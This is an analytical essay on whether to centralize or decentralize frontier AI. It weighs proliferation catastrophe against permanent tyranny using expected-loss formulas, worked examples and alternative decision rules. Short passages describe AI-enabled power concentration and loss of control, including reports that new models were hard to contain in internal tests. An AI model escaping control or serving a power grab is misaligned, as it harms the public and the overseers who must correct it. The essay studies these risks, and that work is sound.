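# Choosing between AI proliferation catastrophe and permanent tyranny

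## What centralizing AI could prevent and what it could cause

When a company finishes training a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) model, the company, or a government with authority over it, must decide whether to offer the model to everyone, share it with a selected few, or keep it from all outsiders. Wide access spreads the model's benefits, along with any help it could give someone who wants to build a weapon. Narrow access denies that help to most people, but it leaves a few with abilities that the rest of society lacks and may be unable to resist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism, but could also lead to totalitarian rule that AI then helps to maintain. The paper calls misuse by citizens "bottom-up" and misuse by those in charge "top-down".

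By late 2026 the choice had become a practical one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones. An intermediate proposal would keep the models inside the companies but let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics or business. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use unreleased models, gives one reason to agree, which is that people inside the company could still misuse the model. It describes a hypothetical executive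 who, with a small number of trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and begins to use it to consolidate power.

### The forms centralizing can take

Centralizing AI means placing the most capable systems under one project, one authority or a few licensed holders, and restricting everyone else's access. Under decentralization, many independent developers and users hold capable AI.

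The most far-reaching way to centralize AI within one country or alliance is a single state-backed project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across almost all mental work) merged into one. The merged project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced. It would also have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its malpractice, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the US government. Much would still depend on its design, which Forethought says could range from a monopoly giving unchecked power to a small group to an accountable project with market mechanisms and thorough checks and balances. In one of the milder designs, the project would do only the initial training and safety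 testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which could adapt them and sell access.

Licensing leaves several developers in business but makes them ask permission. Forethought mentions a version in which separate projects need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. Two proposals in the US Congress in 2026 took a similar approach. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would let the government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. A veto is much weaker than ownership, since the companies still build and run the models.

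Developers can also centralize AI on their own by restricting release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options. In the most closed, outsiders have no access to the model. Developers can instead let people use it through an application such as a chatbot, or allow them to connect their own software to it or pay to train it further. In these cases the developer still runs the model and can monitor its use. With "open-weight" release, anyone may download the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it on their own computer. Nobody can then recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily. A developer can release a model gradually to larger groups and may stop early, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Weights that developers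 withhold can still be stolen, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose similar risks to open ones.

National rules don't govern copies of a model that cross the border. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because, once a developer releases the weights, the risks spread across countries and nobody can reverse the spread. International control would put the most capable AI under an authority shared by several states, or bind those states to common limits. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, and a discouraging one. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) recounts that many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb favored international control of atomic energy after the war, but by then they had little say, and the Soviet Union tested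 its own bomb four years later. A looser system of treaties and nonproliferation efforts emerged instead, and it helped hold the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

These forms differ in degree. A licensing system is effectively a single project if it has only one licence holder, and it comes close to the decentralized option if it licenses every competent applicant. A government could also combine a veto over new models with wide access to older ones. Comparing just "centralized" with "decentralized" makes the reasoning easier to follow but can hide the policies in between.

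### Proliferation catastrophe

A proliferation catastrophe is the devastation of civilization, possibly including human extinction, that follows when dangerous capabilities reach many actors. The worry is about how many people could do great harm if they chose to. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They wanted to bring about the end of the world but were far from having the means. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the attack, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, and that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over.

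Restraint by most holders does not help much if one is enough to cause the disaster. That holder does not have to be malicious. Suppose ten research teams hold a model with biological skills and nine of them think it too dangerous to publish. If the tenth publishes it anyway, that team decides for everyone. So the danger grows with the number of independent holders, even when nearly all of them are careful.

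Experiments are needed to measure how much AI models help novices, and the answer is changing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study to find out why AI had helped beginners so little. It found that the models of mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice. By 2026 the advice had become more accurate. A poor result for one year's models is therefore weak evidence about the next year's, though a would-be attacker still needs more than good advice.

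Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. With a population of a little over eight billion, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths, far more than in any war. Most people would still survive, and their descendants might rebuild. Bostrom chose this threshold because he judged that a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, above all the stronger policing and global governance that he thinks some technologies would call for. His paper also names a stricter standard, existential catastrophe, which covers only extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

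The difference between the two standards matters when weighing catastrophe against tyranny, because one person may use "catastrophe" to mean extinction and another may use it to mean a terrible but temporary collapse.

### Permanent tyranny

Permanent tyranny is abusive control by a person or small group whom nobody can remove and whose rule does not end on its own. Many governments have abused their power, some for generations, but past tyrannies had weak points. Dictators died, and their successors quarrelled. Soldiers sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a regime could not function for long without the cooperation of its officials and workers.

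AI could close these openings. Automated surveillance would let a government collect, process and act on far more information about its citizens than human informers could, and so find opponents before they organize. Automated weapons and security systems would carry out orders without a soldier's consent, which would remove the check that mutiny provides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, and notes that the person who seizes control might be a foreign enemy, someone at the company that built the military systems, or a leader already in office. Rulers would also depend less on citizens' cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an ever smaller group could control a population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries, and that AI systems could keep a regime in power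 after its leader dies.

Even so, centralizing AI is not the same as tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor diffuse access is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence would become harmful and why courts, elections, rival companies or foreign governments would not correct it. The mechanisms above are attempts at that explanation, but they are arguments about what future systems would make possible, since no government has yet ruled in this way.

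Decentralized AI development could also lead to tyranny. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if AI makes economic growth accelerate steeply enough, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when every competitor is on the same growth path. One developer among many might therefore pull away from the rest. Conversely, theft from a centralized project could cause the proliferation that the project was meant to prevent. Since either policy could lead to either disaster, the case for centralizing depends on how much it changes the probability of each.

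### Loss of control to AI itself

A third danger is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The harm comes from the systems' own conduct, whether the people who built them are terrorists, tyrants or well-meaning engineers. According to Mills, this danger was a large part of what troubled the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose newest models had been difficult to contain in internal tests.

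Loss of control over AI matters to the choice between centralized and decentralized development only to the extent that one makes it more likely than the other. Forethought doubts that it is clear which one does. Merging the Western projects would relieve some of the pressure on them to cut corners to beat each other, but it might also prompt China to speed up, making the international race more dangerous.

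### How likely and how bad

Both main dangers are tail risks, meaning outcomes with a low probability and extreme losses. Tail risks are hard to reason about because the usual outcome reveals little about them. A hypothetical policy that turns out well 95 times in 100 would look like a success to nearly everyone who lives under it, but it could still be a bad policy if the other five times end in ruin.

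Any view about a tail risk combines a judgement of how likely the outcome is with a judgement of how bad it would be. Evidence bears on the first, and a person can be factually wrong about it even when nobody can yet prove the mistake. The second also depends on facts, such as how many people would die or how long a regime would last, but people who agree on all of those facts can still disagree about whether losing a billion lives is worse than leaving all later generations under a tyrant.

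Experts in a large survey gave similar estimates for the two dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks (margin of error 15.1 to 27.5 per cent) and 18 per cent for power centralization (12.1 to 24.8 per cent). Most of the two ranges overlap. Assuming pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimates fall to 12 and 11 per cent.

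Neither percentage measures the chance of a proliferation catastrophe or of permanent tyranny. The survey counts an outcome as "catastrophic" from about a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's threshold, and estimates depend heavily on the threshold used. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer to 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. "Power centralization" covers many kinds of unequal wealth and influence, most of them far milder than permanent tyranny.

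Another problem with the scale is that its top level treats a million deaths and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as about equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that lock-in might be worse, closer to 100 million deaths. A reader who ranks lock-in that high can accept the experts' probabilities and still conclude that power centralization deserves much more attention than weapons and cyberattacks.

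## How identical probabilities lead to opposite choices

People usually combine the likelihood of a disaster with its severity by calculating an expected loss. They multiply the probability of each bad outcome by how bad it would be, then add up the results. A 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars has an expected loss of 100 dollars, and so does a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a more general quantity, expected utility, as the average desirability of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected loss is the same average when only the bad outcomes matter.

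The same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility theory the orthodox account of how to choose under uncertainty. It also describes this kind of theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what people should want or believe. The calculation takes a person's probabilities and values as given and identifies the policy with the highest expected utility.

### The break-even weight

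Let p_D be the probability of a proliferation catastrophe under the decentralized option, and p_C its probability under the centralized one. Let q_D and q_C be the corresponding probabilities of permanent tyranny. Severity needs only one more number. If the catastrophe counts as 1, the severity weight w is how bad permanent tyranny is by comparison. Someone with a w of 2 thinks tyranny twice as bad, and would accept up to two extra percentage points of catastrophe risk to be rid of one point of tyranny risk. The expected losses are then:

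Decentralized: p_D + w·q_D

Centralized: p_C + w·q_C

Centralizing is the better policy when its expected loss is smaller. Rearranging the terms gives the condition w·(q_C − q_D) < p_D − p_C. On the left is the tyranny risk that centralizing adds, multiplied by how bad tyranny is. On the right is the catastrophe risk that centralizing removes. Dividing by the added tyranny risk gives the break-even weight, at which the two policies are equally good:

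w* = (p_D − p_C) / (q_C − q_D)

A person should centralize if w, the weight they give tyranny relative to catastrophe, is below the break-even weight w*, and should not if it is above. If centralizing lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by two, w* is 3, and only people who think tyranny is more than three times as bad as the catastrophe have reason to object.

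The formula applies only when centralizing lowers one risk and raises the other. If centralizing lowered both, perhaps because one of many competing developers would otherwise pull ahead and seize control, it would be the better policy at any severity weight. If it raised both, perhaps because a single project was easier to steal from, it would be the worse policy at any weight. In either case, people who agree on the probabilities would also agree on the policy.

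The break-even weight w* depends only on the differences between the policies, so a danger that is equally likely under both, as loss of control to AI might be, does not affect it. Dividing all four probabilities by ten does not change w* either, so someone who thinks both disasters very unlikely can have the same break-even weight as someone who expects one of them within a decade.

The model makes several simplifications. It compares only two policies, although real policies vary by degree. It treats the two disasters as mutually exclusive so that their probabilities can be added, but this rules out a war that leaves a dictator in charge of the survivors. It also assumes that the ordinary benefits of AI are the same under both policies, and that people want to minimize expected loss, a rule that some reject when the stakes are this high.

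The definitions must also stay fixed, because someone who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction, instead of the death of 15 per cent of humanity, has to lower its probability as well as change w.

### Two advisers with the same probabilities

In this illustrative example, the decentralized option carries an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of tyranny, while the centralized option carries chances of 3 per cent and 7 per cent. All four are above zero because either policy could lead to either disaster. Centralizing lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by five, so w* is 5/5, or 1.

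Two imaginary advisers, Ruth and Daniel, accept all four numbers. Ruth thinks permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, since people would at least be alive. Daniel thinks it would be twice as bad, since survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, unlike subjects of a permanent tyranny. The table gives their expected losses in hundredths of a catastrophe.

| Severity weight | Loss if decentralized | Loss if centralized | Better policy |
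|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Ruth) | 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 | 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 | Centralize |
| 1 | 8 + 1 × 2 = 10 | 3 + 1 × 7 = 10 | Either |
| 2 (Daniel) | 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 | 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 | Decentralize |

Ruth and Daniel agree on every fact in the model but reach opposite conclusions. More research on the four probabilities might change both their minds, but if it only confirmed the numbers they already accept, they would still disagree.

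Each policy has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, so someone who merely adds up the chances of disaster will see no difference between them. That person has adopted the middle row of the table, perhaps without noticing. People arguing about "existential risk" often add up the chances this way, because the term covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares totals when it argues that giving a global government the powers Bostrom describes would probably increase existential risk overall. If the total does rise, and such a government lowers the risk of catastrophe but raises that of tyranny, people with a w of 1 or more should oppose it, though people with a lower w might still support it.

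A third adviser who can't decide between Ruth's view and Daniel's might give them even odds. With the catastrophe set at 1, tyranny is 0.5 for Ruth and 2 for Daniel. The average is 1.25, which is above the break-even weight, so she should decentralize. But she could also have set tyranny at 1, which makes the catastrophe 2 for Ruth and 0.5 for Daniel. The average is again 1.25, but now the catastrophe comes out worse, so she should centralize. The answers conflict because each average assumes that Ruth and Daniel agree about how bad one disaster is and differ only about the other. Before averaging, the adviser has to decide which disaster they agree about, if either.

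Uncertainty about a probability doesn't cause this problem, because she can use the average. If she thinks q_C is equally likely to be 3 or 11 per cent, her expected loss is the same as if she were sure it was 7 per cent.

### When the difference in values decides

Ruth and Daniel do not disagree under all circumstances. Suppose that the other three probabilities stay as they are and only q_C, the chance of tyranny under centralized control, changes. Each adviser will support centralizing as long as q_C stays below

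q_D + (p_D − p_C) / w

For Ruth this limit is 2 + 5/0.5, or 12 per cent. For Daniel it is 2 + 5/2, or 4.5 per cent. Both would centralize if q_C were below 4.5 per cent and decentralize if it were above 12 per cent, so they disagree only when it lies between the two limits.

| Chance of tyranny if centralized | Ruth (loss if decentralized: 9) | Daniel (loss if decentralized: 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5: centralize | 9: centralize |
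| 7% | 6.5: centralize | 17: decentralize |
| 15% | 10.5: decentralize | 33: decentralize |

This affects which evidence is worth looking for. A finding that raised q_C from 6 to 10 per cent would be alarming, but neither adviser would change sides. A smaller change, from 6 to 4 per cent, would lead Daniel to favour centralizing, even though his opinion of tyranny had not changed.

The range in which values decide the choice widens as the gap between the two severity weights grows. If Ruth's weight were 0.1 and Daniel's 10, their limits would be 52 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and they would disagree about almost any policy worth debating. The range shrinks when centralizing does less to prevent catastrophe. If it removed only one point of catastrophe risk instead of five, Ruth's limit would fall to 4 per cent and Daniel's to 2.5 per cent, and both would reject centralizing at the original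 7 per cent.

Doing the same with p_C, the chance of catastrophe under centralized control, can change Ruth's choice but not Daniel's. With the other numbers at their original values, Ruth supports centralizing if it brings the chance of catastrophe below 5.5 per cent. Daniel would refuse even if it brought the chance to zero, because his loss would still be 14, against 12 for the decentralized option. Showing him how well a single project could prevent attacks would therefore not persuade him. He would need evidence that centralized control is less likely to end in tyranny than he thought, or that the decentralized option is more dangerous, such as evidence that its chance of catastrophe is above 13 per cent.

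### What a choice reveals

In the model, a person's policy choice shows only which side of w* they are on, and w* depends on their own probabilities. We therefore can't infer from the choice alone that someone who wants to centralize AI cares little about freedom, or that someone who opposes it cares little about mass death.

A hypothetical adviser, Clara, shares Daniel's severity weight of 2 but puts the chance of tyranny under centralized control at 4 per cent. Her expected losses are 12 with decentralization and 11 with centralization, so she votes with Ruth, although they disagree about both how bad tyranny is and how likely it is. If new evidence convinced everyone that the chance was 7 per cent, Clara would switch sides and Ruth would not.

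Published arguments are often just as hard to sort into facts and values. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that more capable AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and "other civilizational dangers", but still opposes centralizing access in the name of safety. That position fits either a high w or an ordinary w combined with a belief that concentrated control would very probably go wrong. *All Watched Over* (2026) mixes facts and values in one sentence, claiming that trying to achieve perfect safety is "doomed to fail" and "will cost us our liberty". The first part predicts that restrictions would remove little risk. The second predicts a loss whose importance depends on the reader's values. The essay compares AI with the McCarthy era and the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed, when some of the threats were real but, it argues,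 the trade-off still wasn't worth it. A reader could agree because the measures did little good or because the loss of liberty was so great, and these two reasons have different implications for AI.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines a general version of this problem, which affects the standard method of inferring people's beliefs from their bets. In one example, a local expert expects a certain candidate to win an election in a remote country, but she regards his victory as such a disaster that no payment she received afterwards would matter to her. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an observer who relied on her bets would get her beliefs wrong. Bets on the end of civilization have the same defect, because the winnings would be worth little afterwards.

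Baccelli also points out that a person's preferences always stay the same if you multiply the probability they give to an event and divide the value of what happens in that event by the same number. (The general version then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.) Daniel's losses of 12 and 17 came from a weight of 2 and tyranny risks of 2 and 7 per cent. A weight of 1 with risks of 4 and 14 per cent produces the same losses, and so does a weight of 0.5, which is Ruth's, with risks of 8 and 28 per cent. Knowing how strongly someone prefers a policy therefore doesn't help separate their probabilities from their values any more than knowing which policy they prefer.

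Baccelli defends the remedy of asking about situations in which the probabilities are fixed by assumption. His main example is a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. To learn how likely Mr. Smith thinks she is to survive, an observer must first ask him to compare imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as having 50 dollars and a living wife. The odds of each lottery are given, so his answers reveal only his values. The observer can then use those values to work out Mr. Smith's beliefs from his actual bets.

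The same approach would work for AI policy. An interviewer could describe a policy with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and no chance of tyranny, then ask what chance of tyranny alone would be equally bad. Daniel would answer 5 per cent and Ruth 20 per cent, and dividing 10 by each answer gives their severity weights. Nobody will ever face that choice, so the interviewer cannot check the answers against what people do. Baccelli accepts this limitation, arguing that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

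Both the betting method and its remedy assume that people choose competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which studies inverse reinforcement learning, the use of computers to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every action. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. They argue that for any reasonable account of someone's goals and biases, there is another, about equally complex, in which the goals are exactly reversed and the person consistently acts against them.

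On this view, an official who centralizes AI might fear tyranny most of all but have reasoned badly. Observers can rule that out only by making assumptions about what counts as good reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. In an ordinary policy dispute, it is usually fair to assume that the other side roughly understands its own position, but less fair to assume that one knows which probabilities that position rests on.

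### The ordinary benefits of access

A preference for wide access may also have nothing to do with either disaster. Konwinski objects that a handful of companies would decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. Those are costs even if nobody ever abuses the power. To include them, let b be the value of the ordinary benefits that people lose under centralizing, on the same scale as the disasters. The expected loss if centralized becomes p_C + w·q_C + b, and the break-even weight becomes

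w* = (p_D − p_C − b) / (q_C − q_D)

With the illustrative numbers, setting b to 1 lowers w* from 1 to 0.8. If b is 2.5, w* falls to 0.5, and Ruth no longer has a reason to prefer centralizing. If b is above 5, w* is negative, so even a person who saw nothing wrong with tyranny should choose wide access.

One unit of b is worth a hundredth of a catastrophe. If "catastrophe" means the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, one unit is equivalent to 12 million deaths. Restricted access might do that much harm if it delayed important medicines for long enough. If "catastrophe" means extinction, one unit is equivalent to more than 80 million deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. A given benefit therefore shifts w* much less for people who define catastrophe as extinction.

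Lost medicines and products are only part of b. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that if governments took more control over the computing power that AI needs, companies might try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. It also warns that centralized power has historically entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent, worsened the reasoning of those in charge and led to poor economic decisions. Most of these harms can occur without permanent tyranny, and when they do, they belong in b. Suppression of dissent is harder to classify because it could also be an early step towards tyranny. An analyst who counts it in both b and q_C must count only the temporary harm in b.

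The sign of b is uncertain too. A single project with pooled resources might make some discoveries sooner, and tighter access might prevent a lot of everyday fraud. If those gains outweighed the losses by one unit, b would be −1 and w* would rise to 1.2.

With b in the formula, the overall level of risk matters again. If the four illustrative probabilities are divided by ten and b stays at 1, centralizing removes only half a point of catastrophe risk, which is less than the benefits it sacrifices, and w* falls to −1. People who think both disasters are unlikely therefore have a reason to favour wide access whatever they think of tyranny, while people who expect disaster can treat the ordinary benefits as a minor correction.

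### Armstrong's comparison for world government

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author on the paper about inferring preferences, had set out the core of this comparison four years earlier. In *Singleton* (July 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, he considered whether people who worry about human extinction should support a world government. The title is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, and a world government is one form it could take.

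Armstrong expected a world government to reduce most of the largest risks. Nuclear war would become less likely, one global strategy would replace many national ones in a pandemic, and workable rules for synthetic biology and AI would become "at least conceivable". But a world government could also become a stable global tyranny equipped with mass surveillance, which he classed as an existential risk. Bostrom argues in *What is a Singleton?* that a single government makes this danger worse. Separate states can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." For Armstrong, the case for a world government therefore depended on whether it would reduce the risk of extinction more than it raised the risk of tyranny.

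In the terms of the model, this sets w at 1. Armstrong also tried to keep other disputes about values out of the calculation. He called a world government "acceptable" if it was at least as good as any developed democracy of the day, so that socialists and libertarians could estimate its chances without first agreeing on an ideal society. He also set aside the drawbacks of inefficient government, which effectively sets b at zero. These simplifications make the problem easier to study, but they don't help people like Ruth and Daniel, who agree that tyranny is unacceptable and disagree about how it compares with catastrophe.

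Armstrong offered only tentative views on the probabilities. From an informal look at history, he suspected that dictatorships were not very stable, that governments were most likely to get worse just after a violent transition, and that severe deterioration became unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. He also recognised that history might be a poor guide, because a world government would have no foreign rivals to pressure it and no neighbours for its citizens to flee to, and because there is no good historical example of a large, modern democracy in isolation.

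A commenter disputed the other half of the comparison, arguing that a world government would have the same internal problems as existing governments and that wars between states would probably become conflicts between factions. Armstrong replied that many countries manage their forests well while international waters are badly overfished, which suggested to him that the obstacle was the need for international cooperation. Another commenter doubted the analogy because an owner can look after a plot of forest, but fish swim between jurisdictions. If the critics are right, p_D − p_C is smaller than Armstrong supposed, and w* is lower.

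Discussions of world government soon turn to safeguards against tyranny, such as complete transparency, strong free speech or a federal structure. Armstrong thought these arguments were mostly a distraction, because showing that a transparent world government is better than a secretive one does not show that either is better than none. Transparency affects the decision only if the transparent version is worth supporting and the secretive version is not. He wrote this as A > X > B, where A and B are the governments with and without the safeguard and X is how good a world government must be to be worth supporting.

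If a safeguard cut the chance of tyranny under centralized control from 7 to 5 per cent, the improvement would be substantial, but neither adviser would change their choice. Ruth already supported centralizing at 7 per cent, and Daniel's limit is 4.5 per cent. If the safeguard cut the chance to 4 per cent, Daniel's expected loss from centralizing would fall from 17 to 11, just below the 12 he expects from the decentralized option, and he would change sides. How much a safeguard matters to a person's choice therefore depends on both how far it reduces the risk and where the remaining risk falls relative to that person's limit.

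One commenter called Armstrong's claim overstated, arguing that transparency is relevant even to someone who will support a world government anyway, provided it makes the result significantly better, and especially if the arrangement is likely to last. This argument holds for Ruth, whose expected loss falls from 6.5 to 5.5 with the safeguard that cuts the chance of tyranny to 5 per cent. She should want the safeguard even though her vote does not depend on it. A reply in the same discussion defended the post as an attempt to reduce the problem to a yes-or-no question, but doubted whether dividing governments into acceptable and unacceptable ones was useful. Armstrong's test identifies the safeguards that could change whether a person supports centralizing, but a government that has already decided to centralize has reason to adopt any safeguard whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

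## Decision rules other than expected loss

Expected loss is an average, and some people doubt that an average is the right guide to a choice that can't be repeated. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed other rules, most of them more cautious. Some need no probabilities, and others need no exact severity weight. In the base example (8 per cent catastrophe and 2 per cent tyranny if decentralized, 3 per cent catastrophe and 7 per cent tyranny if centralized), none of these rules resolves the disagreement between Ruth, whose severity weight is 0.5, and Daniel, whose weight is 2.

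### The worst outcome

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought the rule reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the person choosing does not know them.

Maximin doesn't favor either policy in the base example. Ruth considers catastrophe the worst outcome and Daniel considers tyranny the worst, but both disasters are possible under either policy, so the policies tie for each of them. Comparing the second-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie, because those are also the same under both policies.

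Better odds would not break the tie either. Even if centralizing cut the chance of catastrophe from 8 per cent to one in a million, catastrophe would still be possible, so Ruth would still have no reason under maximin to prefer centralizing. Leonard Savage, another statistician, complained in 1951 that the rule was "ultrapessimistic" and could make people act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they had. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that it leads to absurd decisions. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. But an official who knows this already has some of the probability information that maximin ignores.

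Manski describes a compromise for people who can give a range for a probability but no single figure. They calculate each policy's expected loss at the least favourable probabilities in the range, then choose the policy with the smaller result. If the chance of tyranny under centralized control lies between 3 and 11 per cent, and the other three numbers are known, an adviser following this rule must use 11 per cent, not the average of 7. The break-even weight then falls from 1 to 5/9, or about 0.56. Ruth still narrowly supports centralizing, but someone with a weight of 0.8 would now oppose it. The drawback is that the verdict depends on the least favourable end of the range, which may be the figure that experts know least about.

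### The chance of the worst outcome

A person could also choose whichever policy makes the worst outcome least likely. Ruth would centralize, because that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 8 to 3 per cent. Daniel would decentralize, because that keeps the chance of tyranny at 2 per cent instead of 7. Under this rule, their choices differ only because they disagree about which disaster is worse.

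The rule ignores how much worse one outcome is than the other, so it can require terrible trade-offs. Ruth would have to accept a rise in the chance of tyranny from 2 to 90 per cent if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 8 to 7.9 per cent. That makes sense only for someone who thinks no increase in the risk of tyranny could outweigh even the smallest reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom's "maxipok" principle is similar, but puts all existential catastrophes in one class. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it as advice to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If both disasters in the base example count as existential, maxipok gives another tie.

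Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a case in which minimizing existential risk, the rule known as maxipok, seems to be a mistake. A world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilization 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government a value of 95. Someone who cared only about existential risk would still choose the world government, assuming that its milder authoritarianism did not itself count as an existential catastrophe. A reader objected in a comment that maxipok is a rule of thumb, which people should judge by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. That is a fair defence of using it for quick decisions, but a weaker one for choosing between centralized and decentralized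 AI, where reducing the risk of one kind of existential catastrophe increases the risk of the other.

### Caps on risk

A government might instead set a limit on each danger and reject any policy that exceeds it. If both limits were 5 per cent, it would reject centralizing, which carries a 7 per cent chance of tyranny, and the decentralized option, which carries an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Ruth and Daniel could therefore agree on both limits and have no option left.

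They would then have to loosen one of the caps. Ruth would loosen the cap on tyranny and Daniel the cap on catastrophe, so they would still disagree. Raising both caps together favors centralizing, which becomes permissible at 7 per cent, while decentralizing remains forbidden until the caps reach 8 per cent. Someone with a severity weight of 1, who is indifferent between the policies in the expected-loss model, would therefore centralize simply because that policy's larger risk is one percentage point lower.

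Caps also let a small difference in risk decide whether a policy passes. Under the tyranny cap alone, a policy with a 4.9 per cent chance of tyranny and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass, while one with a 5.1 per cent chance of tyranny and no chance of catastrophe would fail. A defender can reply that caps are meant to rule out intolerable policies before people compare the expected losses of the rest. A firm limit is also harder to argue away than a weighted sum, which always lets a leader excuse a little more tyranny risk by pointing to the lives a policy might save. If no policy passes, that is a good reason to look for another before relaxing the caps.

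### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result any available option would have produced in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) contrasts this rule with maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes, regardless of whether anything better was achievable.

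To apply it here, suppose that AI either makes mass destruction easy or does not, and that whoever would control centralized AI either is abusive or is not. Suppose too that each policy fully prevents the disaster it is meant to prevent. Decentralizing then causes a catastrophe whenever destruction is easy, and centralizing causes permanent tyranny whenever the controller is abusive. With the catastrophe set at 1 and tyranny at w, the losses and regrets are:

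| Circumstances | Loss if decentralized | Loss if centralized | Regret if decentralized | Regret if centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction easy, controller abusive | 1 | w | 1 − w (0 if w is above 1) | w − 1 (0 if w is below 1) |
| Destruction easy, controller not abusive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Destruction hard, controller abusive | 0 | w | 0 | w |
| Destruction hard, controller not abusive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

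The largest regret is 1 for decentralizing and w for centralizing. Ruth should therefore centralize and Daniel should not. The break-even weight is always 1, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities.

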